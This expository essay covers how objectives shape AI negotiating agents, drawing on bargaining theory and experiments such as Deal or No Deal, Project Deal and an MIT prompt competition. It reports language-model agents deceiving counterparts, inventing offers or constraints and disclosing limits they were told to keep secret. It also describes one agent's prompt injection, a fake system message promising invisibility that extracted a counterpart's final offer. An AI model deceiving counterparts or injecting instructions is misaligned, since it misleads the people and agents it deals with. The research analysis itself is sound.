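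This is the most that the supplier can convey when the parties differ by 10 pallets. With a difference of 2 pallets, it could credibly distinguish up to five ranges. With a difference of 25 or more, a rational manufacturer would ignore it. The general condition for $n$ ranges is

$$2n(n-1)d < 1$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two preferred orders as a share of the whole range, here 0.1.

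The model leaves out much of what happens in bargaining. The manufacturer decides alone, so there are no counteroffers and the supplier can't refuse. The parties meet only once, so the supplier has no reputation to lose. The supplier also can't use an invoice to prove what it says.

The model also assumes that the supplier prefers a larger order when the need is larger, so the two sides' interests partly align. Price limits are different because a supplier would like the manufacturer to believe that its costs are high whatever they really are. The manufacturer therefore learns nothing from that claim unless exaggerating could lose the supplier the deal. Priorities are closer to the packing-line example, because both sides benefit when fast delivery goes where it is worth the most.

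### Two early training experiments

The parties in Crawford and Sobel's model reason about what to say. In the late 2010s, researchers began to test whether agents would learn similar behavior from reward alone.

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained agents to divide books, hats and balls by negotiating in written English. Each side had private values for the items, which totaled 10 points, and both sides got nothing if they failed to agree. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, which made them fluent but too willing to compromise. The researchers then trained them further to maximize their own score. Some agents also planned each message by considering ten options, simulating five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sending the message with the highest expected score.

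The agents with both additions averaged 8.3 points to 4.2 against an agent that only imitated people. Against real people, they led by only 4.6 to 4.2. Only 57 percent of those negotiations ended in a deal, which lowered both averages, but even when the two sides agreed, the agents led by only 8.0 to 7.1. The researchers also found "numerous cases" in which agents, without being programmed to do so, showed interest in a worthless item and later gave it up as though making a compromise.

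In the published example, the agent valued each of two hats at 5 points and everything else at zero. It first asked for the hats and all four books, leaving the person only the ball. When the person refused, it asked for just the hats. The person accepted, so the agent got 10 points and the person got 6.

Lewis and colleagues conclude that their agents learned to deceive. The training gives this some support, because the agents were rewarded only for their own score and the people they had first imitated were generally honest. But the agent only asked for the books, which were worthless to it, and never wrote that it valued them, so the request was misleading at most. An agent also loses nothing by asking for a worthless item when the other side may let it have it, so it could pick up the habit without representing what the other person would believe. The researchers don't report how often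 the agents used the tactic. We would need that rate, and the rate for the imitating agent, to tell how much of it came from the reward.

The feint may also have been unnecessary. With those values, the deal the agent reached has the largest total gain of any available deal, the largest product of the two sides' gains, and the largest gain for whichever side gains less, so an honest agent with a joint objective would have proposed it in its first message.

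Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, varied the agents' objectives. Pairs of agents divided peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each agent knew only its own values. Selfish agents received their own score as a reward, while prosocial agents received the sum of both scores. In some runs, the agents could see each other's proposals, which were binding if accepted. In others, they could exchange only strings of symbols that had no meaning before training.

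| Share of the highest possible joint score | Selfish pair | Prosocial pair |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 77% | 95% |
| Symbols only | 75% | 99% |
| Symbols and visible proposals | 87% | 92% |

Selfish agents did not benefit from the symbols and mostly repeated a single one regardless of what they wanted. Prosocial agents used them to convey information. A program trained on the messages recovered the second agent's hidden values 81 percent of the time for prosocial pairs and 25 percent for selfish pairs, compared with 20 percent by chance. The first prosocial agent's messages revealed almost nothing, apparently because the pair had settled on one agent to report its values and the other to work out the division.

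This fits the prediction that talk is informative when interests coincide, though the practical benefit was small because prosocial pairs already reached 95 percent in silence. The packing-line example shows that some communication is possible even when interests differ by a finite amount, so Cao and colleagues overstate Crawford and Sobel's result when they say it showed that none should be expected. The selfish agents may also have failed for reasons other than their objective. They had no memory of earlier games, so they could not punish a liar, and the researchers suspect that repeated play would give them a reason to be truthful. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* mentions a similar failure among self-interested agents in different games.

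The experiment also confirms that openness is risky when the other side is selfish. In a further test, one agent trained with a group of ten others and then played against the prosocial ones. When the group had one prosocial member and the agents saw each other's proposals, a selfish agent that moved first got 81 percent of the maximum it could get from that member. The figure rose to 96 percent when the agents also had name tags, which let the selfish agent learn to recognise its easiest partner.

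### What language-model agents reveal

Language-model agents can already use human language, and they start each negotiation with disclosure habits that their principals didn't choose. Evidence suggests that they often reveal too much.

In Shah, Agarwal and colleagues' *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), agents bargained over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The buyer's private limit was $235,000 and the seller's was $225,000. The researchers ran 100 negotiations with each of four small OpenAI models, using the same model on both sides, and compared them with earlier negotiations between people who had received similar instructions. With three of the models, sellers often disclosed their limit early, although their instructions forbade it. People typically settled at $230,000, halfway between the limits. The median price for GPT-4.1-mini was $225,000, the seller's limit, which left the seller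 with no gain.

The disclosures can't fully explain these prices. GPT-4o-mini also had a median of $225,000, but Shah and colleagues don't single out its sellers for revealing their limit in conversation. With all four models, buyers kept their offers close to $225,000, so some sellers may have done badly because buyers held firm rather than because they revealed their limit. The researchers don't say what share of sellers broke the instruction.

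The same models that gave away their own limits also sometimes invented alternative offers. Agents using o4-mini did so in 7 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent for GPT-4.1-nano and 3 percent for people. Neither behaviour follows reliably from the specified objective, which was the same throughout.

A principal can reduce the risk by keeping its limit from the agent. The manufacturer could give its agent a target price and have a separate program reject any contract above €11. The agent then can't reveal the limit, but it may also bargain less well without knowing it.

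In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied disclosure in a setting where economic theory predicts who should tell the truth. A buyer and a seller negotiated how many units the buyer would order and the total price. The buyer knew whether demand for the product would be high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The seller knew only that the two were equally likely. The seller can claim more profit from a high-demand buyer, so that buyer has a reason to pose as a low-demand one, while a low-demand buyer has a reason to make its situation clear.

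The researchers ran 2,160 of these negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, each bargaining against itself. Another language model then classified what each of the buyer's messages conveyed about demand.

| Average share of a buyer's messages | High demand | Low demand |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 48.2% | 52.1% |
| Withholding | 47.8% | 46.5% |
| Deceptive | 4.0% | 1.4% |

The differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but small. Buyers with nearly opposite incentives told the truth at almost the same rate, which suggests that general habits affected their messages more than calculations of what they would lose by being honest.

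Buyers that did not state their demand could still reveal it through their offers. When buyers made the opening offer, those with high demand asked for 77.8 units on average and those with low demand asked for 41.6. A seller that understood the situation could usually infer the demand from the order, even if the message did not mention it. An agent that is supposed to withhold information therefore has to be as careful about its offers as about its messages.

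Liang and Xu also had the classifier read the buyers' private reasoning, which a model produces before its message and the other side doesn't see. On this measure, high-demand buyers tried to pass as low-demand ones in 13.8 percent of their turns, and low-demand buyers misrepresented themselves in 1.3 percent. The 13.8 percent is well above the 4.0 percent for deceptive messages, possibly because buyers sometimes posed as low-demand buyers by ordering less, without stating anything false. However, the two classifications used different categories, so the comparison is loose.

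More capable models posed more often. The average rate across both types of buyer was 11.1 percent for the providers' best models, 6.9 percent for the middle tier and 4.5 percent for the weakest. But how often they posed did not follow the incentives closely. High-demand buyers that lost the most from delay posed in 9.2 percent of their turns, while those as patient as the seller did so in 17.8 percent. In theory, buyers that lose more from delay should pose more, because the seller can take more from them once it knows their demand.

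Other tactics were more common across buyers and sellers combined. The classifier found agents hiding how profitable a deal was for them in 14.1 percent of turns and inventing constraints in 9.4 percent. It also flagged agents in 56.5 percent of turns for appealing to fairness while their private reasoning was purely self-interested, although a negotiator can want a profit and still believe that its price is fair. Liang and Xu call these labels exploratory because no person validated them.

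It is also unclear whether talking helped the agents' principals. When the researchers let agents exchange only offers, without messages, buyers using GPT-5-mini got an average of 51.3 percent of the gain, up from 41.9 percent. With Google's stronger models, the split shifted in favour of sellers instead. Disclosure and persuasion could each explain some of this, but the experiment doesn't separate them.

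### Changing the instruction

Liang and Xu gave every agent the same kind of goal, so their results can't show what a different objective would do. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) changed the agents' instructions and kept the rest of the situation fixed. Their agents played a four-player board game based on Risk, in which each player has a secret set of territories to conquer and the first to succeed wins. Players can negotiate in private, but nothing enforces their promises. The agents ran on six models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, and the researchers tested each instruction from the same 162 starting positions.

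| Added instruction | Negotiations with deception | Promises kept | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 70.6% | 22.2% |
| Stay with one partner | 7.4% | 77.0% | 16.7% |
| Ask for more military support | 22.9% | 69.6% | 30.9% |
| Propose deals that favour you | 30.3% | 63.9% | 30.9% |
| Use deception when necessary | 83.0% | 62.2% | 32.7% |

As expected, agents deceived more when told to use deception. The instruction to propose favourable deals is more relevant to commerce, because a purchasing manager might write something similar. It told agents to make ambitious requests and persuade the other side of the benefits. It didn't mention deceit, but deception still rose by about nine percentage points. In Project Deal, an instruction to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices, so this kind of instruction may make an agent less honest even when it doesn't get the principal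 a better price.

Pursuing self-interest does not always make agents more deceptive. Agents told to seek more support won as many games as those told to propose favourable deals, but their rate of deception hardly changed. This may be because "ask for support" specifies what to request, while "persuade them to see the benefits of your terms" encourages an agent to present a bad deal as a good one.

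Agents may deceive more in a board game where betrayal is part of the fun than they would when buying pallets. The measure of deception is also broad. O'Neill and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge from the transcripts and the agents' private reasons whether there was any deception, and told it to include "hiding material intent in bad faith". Some of the cases it counted may be closer to withholding than to lying. However, the same judge assessed every condition, so the broad definition alone would not explain the differences between them.

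The largest drop in deception came from telling agents to choose one partner and return to it every turn, an instruction that did not mention honesty. Deception fell to about a third of its usual rate. An agent that needs the same ally next turn has more to lose from being caught, and with only one ally it also has fewer conflicting promises to hide. A manufacturer that expects to buy from the same supplier for ten years might get a more truthful agent by telling it so. Agents given this instruction seemed to win the game less often, although the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

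## How the objective shapes what the agent concedes

An agent that keeps its limit secret still has to decide when to lower its demands and by how much. These decisions don't reliably reveal its motives, although people often assume that a negotiator who concedes quickly cares about the other side and that one who holds out wants as much as possible. Agents with the same objective can concede early, late or hardly at all, and two agents that pursue only their own principals' interests can still sign a balanced contract.

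### Which side gives way

In 1930 the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed a rule for which of two bargainers should make the next concession. Each side calculates what share of its gain it would lose if it accepted the other's offer instead of getting its own:

$$\text{share lost} = \frac{\text{gain from own offer} - \text{gain from the other side's offer}}{\text{gain from own offer}}$$

The side with the smaller share concedes.

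The share of its gain that a party would lose by accepting the other side's offer is the largest risk of a breakdown it should be willing to run. Suppose the buyer's agent opens with A and the supplier's with D. The buyer gains 90 from A and 48 from D. If it insists on A, and the supplier walks out with probability $p$ and gives in otherwise, the buyer gains $90(1-p)$ on average. That beats the certain 48 from accepting D only if $p$ is below 42/90, or about 47 percent. The supplier gains 47 from D and only 5 from A, so it should hold out as long as the risk is below 42/47, or about 89 percent. The buyer's limit is lower, so it gives way first.

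| Buyer's offer | Supplier's offer | Share the buyer would lose | Share the supplier would lose | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | D | 42/90 = 46.7% | 42/47 = 89.4% | Buyer moves to B |
| B | D | 27/75 = 36.0% | 17/47 = 36.2% | Buyer moves to C |
| C | D | 7/55 = 12.7% | 2/47 = 4.3% | Supplier accepts C |

C is also the contract that Nash's product rule picks, and this is no accident. Let the buyer's offer give the two sides gains of $b_1$ and $s_1$, and let the supplier's offer give them $b_2$ and $s_2$. The buyer concedes when

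$$1 - \frac{b_2}{b_1} < 1 - \frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

which rearranges to $b_2 s_2 > b_1 s_1$. So the side whose offer has the smaller product always gives way, and the concessions stop at the largest product available. John Harsanyi pointed out this connection in 1956. In the second round the products were 2,250 and 2,256, so it was nearly a tie. If B had been worth 31 to the supplier instead of 30, the supplier would have moved first, to C, and the buyer would then have accepted it.

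Neither agent valued the other side's gain for its own sake. Each considered it only to judge how hard the other would fight. A balanced contract therefore doesn't prove that the agents had a joint objective, because a pair instructed to maximise the product of the two sides' gains would also have signed C. Changing the payoffs wouldn't distinguish the two pairs either, since both would move to whichever contract then had the largest product. They could be distinguished by giving each buyer's agent a supplier that signs anything, because the one-sided agent would take A while the product-maximising agent would still propose C.

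How much a one-sided agent concedes also depends on its alternatives. Suppose the buyer finds another supplier whose contract is worth 45 points to it. Its gains over walking away shrink to 45 under A, 30 under B, 10 under C and 3 under D. When the buyer proposes A and the supplier proposes D, the buyer would lose 93 percent of its gain by accepting D, so the supplier concedes first and moves to C. The buyer then moves to B, and the supplier accepts. The buyer has conceded one step instead of two, even though its objective is the same.

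Zeuthen's rule requires each side to know the other's gains and to trust the other to follow the rule, which limits its use as a guide for real agents. In the last round of the original example, the supplier loses only 2 points by accepting C. But if it could convince the buyer that D was final, the buyer would do better to sign D for 48 points than to leave with nothing. A supplier with a reputation for never conceding could beat an agent that concedes by the rule.

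### How the clock sets the pace

An agent that sees only its own column can let time decide. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings described a family of such tactics in 1998, in which the agent starts at an opening offer and reaches its limit exactly at the deadline $T$:

$$\text{offer at time } t = \text{opening} + (\text{limit} - \text{opening}) \times \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The agent concedes late if $\beta$ is below 1 and early if it is above 1. Negotiation researchers call conceding late "boulware", after a General Electric executive known for making one offer and sticking to it.

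Suppose the manufacturer's agent opens at €9 per pallet and will pay at most €11, while the supplier steadily lowers its price from €12 to €10.

| Buyer's setting | Share conceded at half time | Offer at half time | Final price | Share of time used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tough ($\beta = 0.2$) | 3% | €9.06 | €10.20 | 90% |
| Linear ($\beta = 1$) | 50% | €10.00 | €10.50 | 75% |
| Soft ($\beta = 5$) | 87% | €10.74 | €10.80 | 60% |

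All three agents negotiate the lowest price they can for the manufacturer, within the same limit. But halfway through the negotiating time, one seems to be conceding almost nothing, while another has conceded most of what it can.

The soft setting can be the right choice even for a purely one-sided agent. This supplier lowers its price by €0.20 in each tenth of the available time. If idle machines cost the manufacturer more than €0.20 per pallet in each tenth, waiting costs more than it saves, and the soft agent serves its principal best. If delay costs less, the tough agent is the better choice.

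Holding out is riskier when both sides do it. Suppose the supplier's agent also uses $\beta = 0.2$ and has a limit of €10.90. Any price from €10.90 to €11 would work for both sides, but in an hour of talks their offers don't meet until the last 24 seconds. If either side takes half a minute to reply, they miss the deal.

Faratin and colleagues also described agents that imitate the other side's concessions, conceding more to a supplier that has just conceded more. An observer could easily mistake this for a sense of fairness.

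*Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the strongest evidence for hard bargaining. The study compared people, several language models and specially built Bayesian agents (programs that update numerical estimates as evidence comes in) in the same multiplayer bargaining games. The Bayesian agents made aggressive proposals that the others frequently rejected, but they still extracted the most value. A rejection does little harm when an agent can simply propose something else, but the agent loses the whole deal if the counterpart leaves.

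### The same bicycle for $65 and $38

Unless someone specifies how quickly a language-model agent should concede, its concessions depend on how it interprets its instructions. In Anthropic's Project Deal, the office market described earlier, two models bargained for the same people over the same goods, so the two can be compared.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. Opus represented everybody in two of them, and in the other two each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Haiku instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, so people would hand over the goods its agents sold, but participants didn't know which market was real until they had filled in a survey. Each participant had $100 to spend. The agents took turns at random to post an item, make an offer or close a deal.

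Participants were randomly assigned to Haiku or Opus, which makes the comparison between models much better than if they had chosen a model themselves. They completed about two more deals when Opus represented them. Their items were also about seven percentage points more likely to sell, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The clearest price comparison covers 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once through each model. Opus got an average of $3.64 more per item.

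One of the items was a ten-year-old folding bicycle in need of repair. The buyer's agent, which was playing a cowboy at its principal's request, said it had up to $100 for the right bike. The seller's agent asked for $75. The buyer's agent pointed to the tires and a faulty latch and proposed that they "meet in the middle at $55", although it had not offered the $35 that would have made $55 the middle. The seller's agent suggested splitting the difference at $65, and the buyer's agent accepted.

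Each agent conceded $10. The buyer's agent revealed its $100 figure, which a stricter one would have kept private, but the seller's agent never tried to use it. When Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer, it got $38.

The sale of a lab-grown ruby suggests that some of Opus's advantage came from its opening prices. Opus asked for $60, and several interested buyers bid the price up to $65. Haiku asked for $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. So $20 of the $30 difference was already present in the opening prices. This fits Cosentino and colleagues' finding that language-model agents' final deals depend heavily on their opening offers.

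Both models worked from the same interview, so they were given the same objective. Opus may have been better at finding a good price, or it may have tried harder, and the market results don't show which. Anthropic also cautions that its price comparison includes only completed sales, and that the agents' choices influenced which sales took place. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, the estimates overstate how much better it was at haggling.

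Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports a smaller advantage in retail price negotiations. Buyers with weaker agents paid around 2 percent more than they would have with agents as capable as the seller's, whereas in Project Deal, Opus saved buyers about 12 percent of the mean price.

Participants barely noticed a difference between the deals Opus and Haiku made for them. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus at 4.05 and deals made by Haiku at 4.06. A principal who looks only at finished deals may therefore not realize that the agent gave away too much.

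### What toughness was worth

Instructions to bargain hard had no clear effect on prices in Project Deal. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining, then compared their results with everyone else's. Anthropic reports an advantage of about $1 for aggressive sellers after adjusting for their higher asking prices, but it describes this measure as a fraction of the gap between asking price and minimum price, so the unit is unclear. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than other buyers.

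None of these effects was statistically significant, but they may not have been small. The published estimate for buyers and its p-value imply a 95 percent confidence interval that runs very roughly from paying $3.30 less per item to paying $4.50 more. An aggressive instruction could have saved buyers more than the $2.45 they saved by having Opus, and a market of this size could have been too small to detect it. The estimates for the chance of a sale are also similar, about 5 percentage points for an aggressive instruction and 7 for Opus, and neither is significant. Project Deal establishes that the model affected prices, but not that an aggressive instruction had less effect.

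The adjustment for asking prices may also hide some of the effect of the tough instruction. The adjustment is right if the aggressive sellers asked for more because they owned more valuable things. But if they named high prices because they wanted to bargain hard, the asking price was part of the tough instruction, and adjusting for it removed the part that worked. It may be that telling an agent to "ask for $60" changes what it gets, but telling it to "be tough" mostly doesn't.

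Participants also chose their own instructions, so those who asked their agents to be tough may have differed in other ways. Anthropic acknowledges some tension between its result and 2025 work by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents performed.

### Trading books

A better test is to give the same agents different instructions and run the market again. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched, haggled and struck deals on an open trading floor. Afterwards, the researchers reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The same person's agent can trade the same book under each instruction, so differences between instructions can't be due to tough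 principals owning better things.

The model again had more effect than the instructions on how well an agent negotiated. This evidence is considerably better than Project Deal's, though it comes from a friendly setting where people were passing along books they no longer wanted.

The agents' limited knowledge of their principals did more harm than the way they traded. Each participant ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with the participant's on 61 percent of pairs. A typical agent therefore ordered about 27 of the 45 pairs correctly, compared with the 22 or 23 expected from guessing. Anthropic reasonably calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat.

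An agent that misjudges its principal's preferences could easily concede without detecting it. Suppose it gives up a crime novel for a history of Venice because it estimates that its principal prefers the history. The trade is a gain by the agent's scores, so a record of its offers would show no concession. If the principal actually prefers the novel, the principal has lost the better book. Telling the agent to bargain harder would only make it push harder for the wrong book.

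### Ruthless agents and therapists

A competition at MIT showed much clearer effects of instructions. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues invited people to write prompts for negotiating agents, then had every agent bargain against every other. The paper's first version covers 253 participants and about 120,000 negotiations. The version published in PNAS covers over 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). In the final round, agents bargained over the price of a chair, over a lease and over a job offer. The lease and the job offer involved several issues, so the two sides could increase their total gain by trading one issue against another.

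All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences between them came mainly from the prompts. The researchers had GPT-4.5 score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs) and separately for dominance (assertiveness and a focus on self-interest). One researcher checked a sample of the scores.

Warm agents reached deals more often in every kind of negotiation. In the lease and job negotiations, they also earned more points for themselves and created more value overall. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones. Dominant agents earned more points per deal in those negotiations, though they created less value with the other side.

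Lower average scores per deal don't necessarily mean that warm agents concede more to counterparts who would have accepted tougher terms. Suppose an agent meets ten counterparts. Six would sign a contract that gives the agent 80 points, and the other four would never go beyond 40. A cold agent demands 80 every time and closes six deals, for an average of 80 points per deal and a total of 480. A warm agent gets the same 80 from the first six and settles for 40 with the rest. It averages only 64 points per deal but earns 640 in total, and it conceded nothing to anyone who would have given it more. A comparison limited to completed deals leaves out the four that the cold agent failed to close.

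An agent's friendly manner is a poor guide to its objective, as two of the prompts show. An agent called The Art of the Deal had instructions to "secure the best deal for yourself using ruthless tactics". Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value, which was its only objective. Therapist 2.0 had instructions to put rapport above everything and to act as a therapist, not a negotiator, but also to use what it learned from listening to "get every drop of value you can out of this deal." It did well at closing deals and claiming value, and its counterparts rated it highly.

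Even the warmest-sounding agent can have an entirely one-sided objective. Therapist 2.0 treated the other side's satisfaction as a means of reaching agreement. The tactic worked because its counterparts could walk away, as the researchers had explicitly told every agent in their standard instructions. Ruthlessness might work better when the counterpart has no better option than to keep talking, as may have been true in the games with Bayesian agents.

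Inject+Voss, the agent that claimed the most value, mostly avoided having to concede. It used prompt injection, sending its counterpart a message disguised as a system instruction. In the message, it asked for three offers, from the opening one to the best and final, and falsely promised that the answer "will not be visible to me". Once it knew the counterpart's final offer, it could hold out for it, replying "how am I supposed to do that?" whenever the counterpart proposed anything worse.

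Vaccaro and colleagues report that the AI agents that negotiated with Inject+Voss rated it among the worst 4 percent of agents. Its creator worked for a company that sells AI negotiation software to large corporations. The AI agents' ratings correlated moderately (0.54) with the ratings that people gave in a separate part of the competition.

The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared for each negotiation by reasoning through its objectives, the value of each issue, the other side's likely priorities and when to walk away. It reached agreement in 81 percent of its negotiations and ranked above about 99 percent of agents for value created and 93 percent for value claimed. Although nobody had told it to be selfless, it seems to have raised both scores by conceding on the right issues.

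The competition also has limits. The researchers measured warmth in prompts that people had written freely, so a warm prompt may also have been longer or better organised. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, partly because it followed instructions more faithfully in pilot tests than the other OpenAI models and settings they tried. The effects of prompts therefore look larger than they might with a model that follows instructions less faithfully.

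### Habit or low stakes

Instructions clearly made a difference in the MIT competition but had little measurable effect on prices in Anthropic's Project Deal. Language models may bargain in much the same way whatever their instructions are, or Project Deal's markets may have given the agents too little to bargain over.

The evidence for habit comes from models that behave the same way when their incentives change. Buyers in Liang and Xu's experiment told the truth about demand at nearly the same rate whether honesty helped or hurt them. The cowboy's haggling also looks like habit. Both agents chose the midpoint, a familiar way to settle a price, and neither seems to have worked out what the other would accept.

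However, prompts can change how these agents bargain. In Luca and colleagues' experiment, the emotion that a prompt assigned to buyers affected how often they closed deals and how large a discount they got. In O'Neill and colleagues' board game, agents told to ask for more support won more often. If habits explain Project Deal, they must therefore be narrower than a general tendency to ignore instructions. Perhaps prompts easily change a model's tone and its willingness to accept a deal, but have less effect on what price it treats as reasonable.

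The low-stakes explanation also has some support. The goods were cheap, the traders were colleagues, and Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive. If a seller wants at least $10 for a lamp and the buyer will pay at most $12, even the toughest instruction can move the price by only $2. A hard bargainer also had to compete with more than 500 listings.

However, Opus and Haiku traded in that same market, and the choice between them did change prices, so better bargaining could evidently win some money. Part of Opus's advantage may have come from finding keener buyers rather than from conceding less, which would be consistent with the low-stakes explanation and with Anthropic's caution about completed sales. But that is unlikely to explain its advantage on the bicycle, where the buyer was the same both times.

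Low stakes alone therefore don't explain the weak effect of instructions. Habit and the vagueness of what the participants asked for probably contribute too. "Negotiate hard" doesn't say where to open, how fast to concede or when to leave, while the best MIT prompts covered much of this after days of testing against rivals. Project Swap's reruns would help decide between habit and stakes if they covered markets with more at risk. A researcher could give one model the same tough instruction in two sets of negotiations, with the parties' limits €1 apart in the first and €1,000 apart in the second. If the instruction won the model a larger share of the difference in the second set, low stakes would have been hiding its effect. If the share stayed the same, the model's habits would be the better explanation.

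A manufacturer that wants a firm negotiator can avoid much of the uncertainty by replacing the word "firm" with numbers: open at €9, offer no more than €10 before half the time has passed, and never go above €11. It should still check that the agent obeys. Stanford HAI describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost about $1,000. The agent bargained the price down to $900 and bought the phone, spending $400 more than the buyer wanted.

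## Why a principal may give the agent an objective that differs from its own

A manufacturer that tells its agent never to pay more than €11 is normally giving its real limit. It could instead set the limit at €10, and the agent would then refuse a price of €10.50 that the manufacturer would gladly pay. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to want faithful agents, which act on their principals' preferences. But an agent's objective also affects how the other side bargains, so a principal can sometimes do better by giving its agent an objective that differs from its own.

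### A delegate that refuses less than 40

Suppose a supplier proposes how to divide 100 points of gain with a manufacturer, in whole points, and the manufacturer can only accept or refuse. If the manufacturer refuses, neither side gets anything. The supplier knows the manufacturer would accept anything above 0, so it offers 1 and keeps 99.

Now the manufacturer sends an agent with an instruction to refuse anything below 40, and shows the supplier the instruction. The supplier offers 40, because keeping 60 is better than getting nothing. The manufacturer gains 39 points by using an agent that refuses offers the manufacturer would accept. Economists call this strategic delegation. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) is the classic source for the broader idea that negotiators can gain by limiting their own options.

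The supplier must be able to see the instruction. Otherwise it still offers 1, the agent refuses, and the manufacturer gets nothing, which is worse than if it had negotiated for itself. The instruction must also be hard to withdraw, but a manufacturer can edit a prompt in seconds. A supplier that expects the manufacturer to overrule its agent will offer 1 and wait.

Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, report that critics harshly attacked models that assume everyone can see the delegate's contract, arguing that a hidden contract can't commit anyone to anything. Fershtman and Gneezy grant that this intuition may be convincing but say the formal analysis is less obvious. According to Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, hidden delegation can still benefit the principal, depending on whether the delegate is given incentives or instructions, whether the parties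 might meet repeatedly, and how likely the other side is to observe the arrangement.

In the example, if the supplier sees the instruction with probability $q$ and otherwise offers 1, the manufacturer averages $40q$ points. That is better than a certain 1 point whenever $q$ is above 2.5 percent. A supplier that can't see the instruction may still guess that there is one. If it believes that a share $r$ of manufacturers use such agents, an offer of 1 earns it $99(1-r)$ on average, while an offer of 40 earns a certain 60, so it offers 40 once $r$ exceeds about 39 percent. A manufacturer with a long record of walking away might benefit from its reputation without showing anyone a prompt.

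### When both sides send one

The supplier can use the same tactic. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) studied games in which players hire delegates under contracts that everyone knows. They showed that every Pareto-efficient outcome of the original game can become the only equilibrium once delegates play it. (An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice.) So public contracts can support cooperation as well as toughness, but the theorem doesn't determine which efficient outcome the parties will reach.

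A principal that tells its agent to insist on a larger share may end up with nothing, because the other side may insist too. Suppose two principals are dividing 100 points, and each tells its agent either to insist on 60 or to be flexible. Two flexible agents get 50 each, a flexible agent facing an insistent one settles for 40, and two insistent agents reach no deal and get nothing. If the other side insists with probability $p$, insisting earns an average of $60(1-p)$ points and flexibility earns $50(1-p) + 40p$, so insisting is better only when $p$ is below 20 percent. When each principal insists one time in five, neither can raise its average by changing how often it insists. One negotiation in 25 then fails, and each side averages 48 points, compared with 50 if both were always flexible.

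Agents can deadlock even when principals can see each other's instructions, if both principals fix their own before looking. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that if AI systems can verify each other's decision procedures, aggressive commitments may become more credible and therefore more attractive. Two agents committed to different fairness rules can also deadlock, even if neither is greedy.

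### Distortions that nobody planned

A principal can end up with an agent whose objective differs from its own without understanding any of this. *What to Maximize if You Must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) compares players who maximise their actual payoffs with players whose preferences are distorted, for example by overconfidence or concern for others. In almost every game, and for almost every family of distortions, some degree of distortion benefits the player because it changes how opponents play.

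In a market with two suppliers, for example, each supplier's agent chooses how many pallets to sell, and the price per pallet in euros is 12 minus the total number sold, in thousands. If there are no costs and both agents maximise revenue, each sells 4,000 pallets at €4 and earns €16,000. In a second case, one agent's objective adds an imaginary bonus of €0.30 per pallet, and the rival knows this.

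| First agent's objective | First agent sells | Rival sells | Price | First supplier's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,000 | 4,000 | €4.00 | €16,000 |
| Revenue plus bonus, rival knows | 4,200 | 3,900 | €3.90 | €16,380 |
| Revenue plus bonus, rival doesn't know | 4,150 | 4,000 | €3.85 | €15,978 |

The agent sells more than it would if it shared its supplier's true objective, but a small departure from the best choice costs very little, here about €22. The supplier gains much more because its rival cuts back. A supplier that tried several agents and kept whichever earned the most would keep the one with the distorted objective, without knowing why it did well.

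Heifetz and colleagues assume a selection process in which types that earn more become more common. For a distorted objective to help, opponents must also respond to it, although *What to Maximize if You Must* shows that pure payoff maximisers need not prevail even when opponents observe preferences imperfectly. The useful distortion in this market is a taste for volume, but in other games it might be spite or generosity.

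Such distortions may not last, however. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* explains that newcomers can invade a population that behaves inefficiently if they imitate its behaviour towards everyone else but cooperate with one another. In the pallet market, these would be agents that compete hard with ordinary rivals but restrain themselves when they recognise a copy. Such agents need more complicated strategies, though, and the extra effort of learning and running them may protect the simpler distorted ones.

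### A platinum sphere

Tough agents win a larger share at the risk of a breakdown. A principal can also alter its agent's objective to try to make breakdowns less harmful. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this idea at CLR in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goals" in 2017.

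In Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Bob might threaten to kill Alice unless she gives him money. Alice prepares by adopting a new goal of preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. If she cares about this strongly enough, and Bob knows it, he can threaten to make the sphere instead. She may still pay, ideally exactly as often as before. But if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes the sphere and Alice stays alive.

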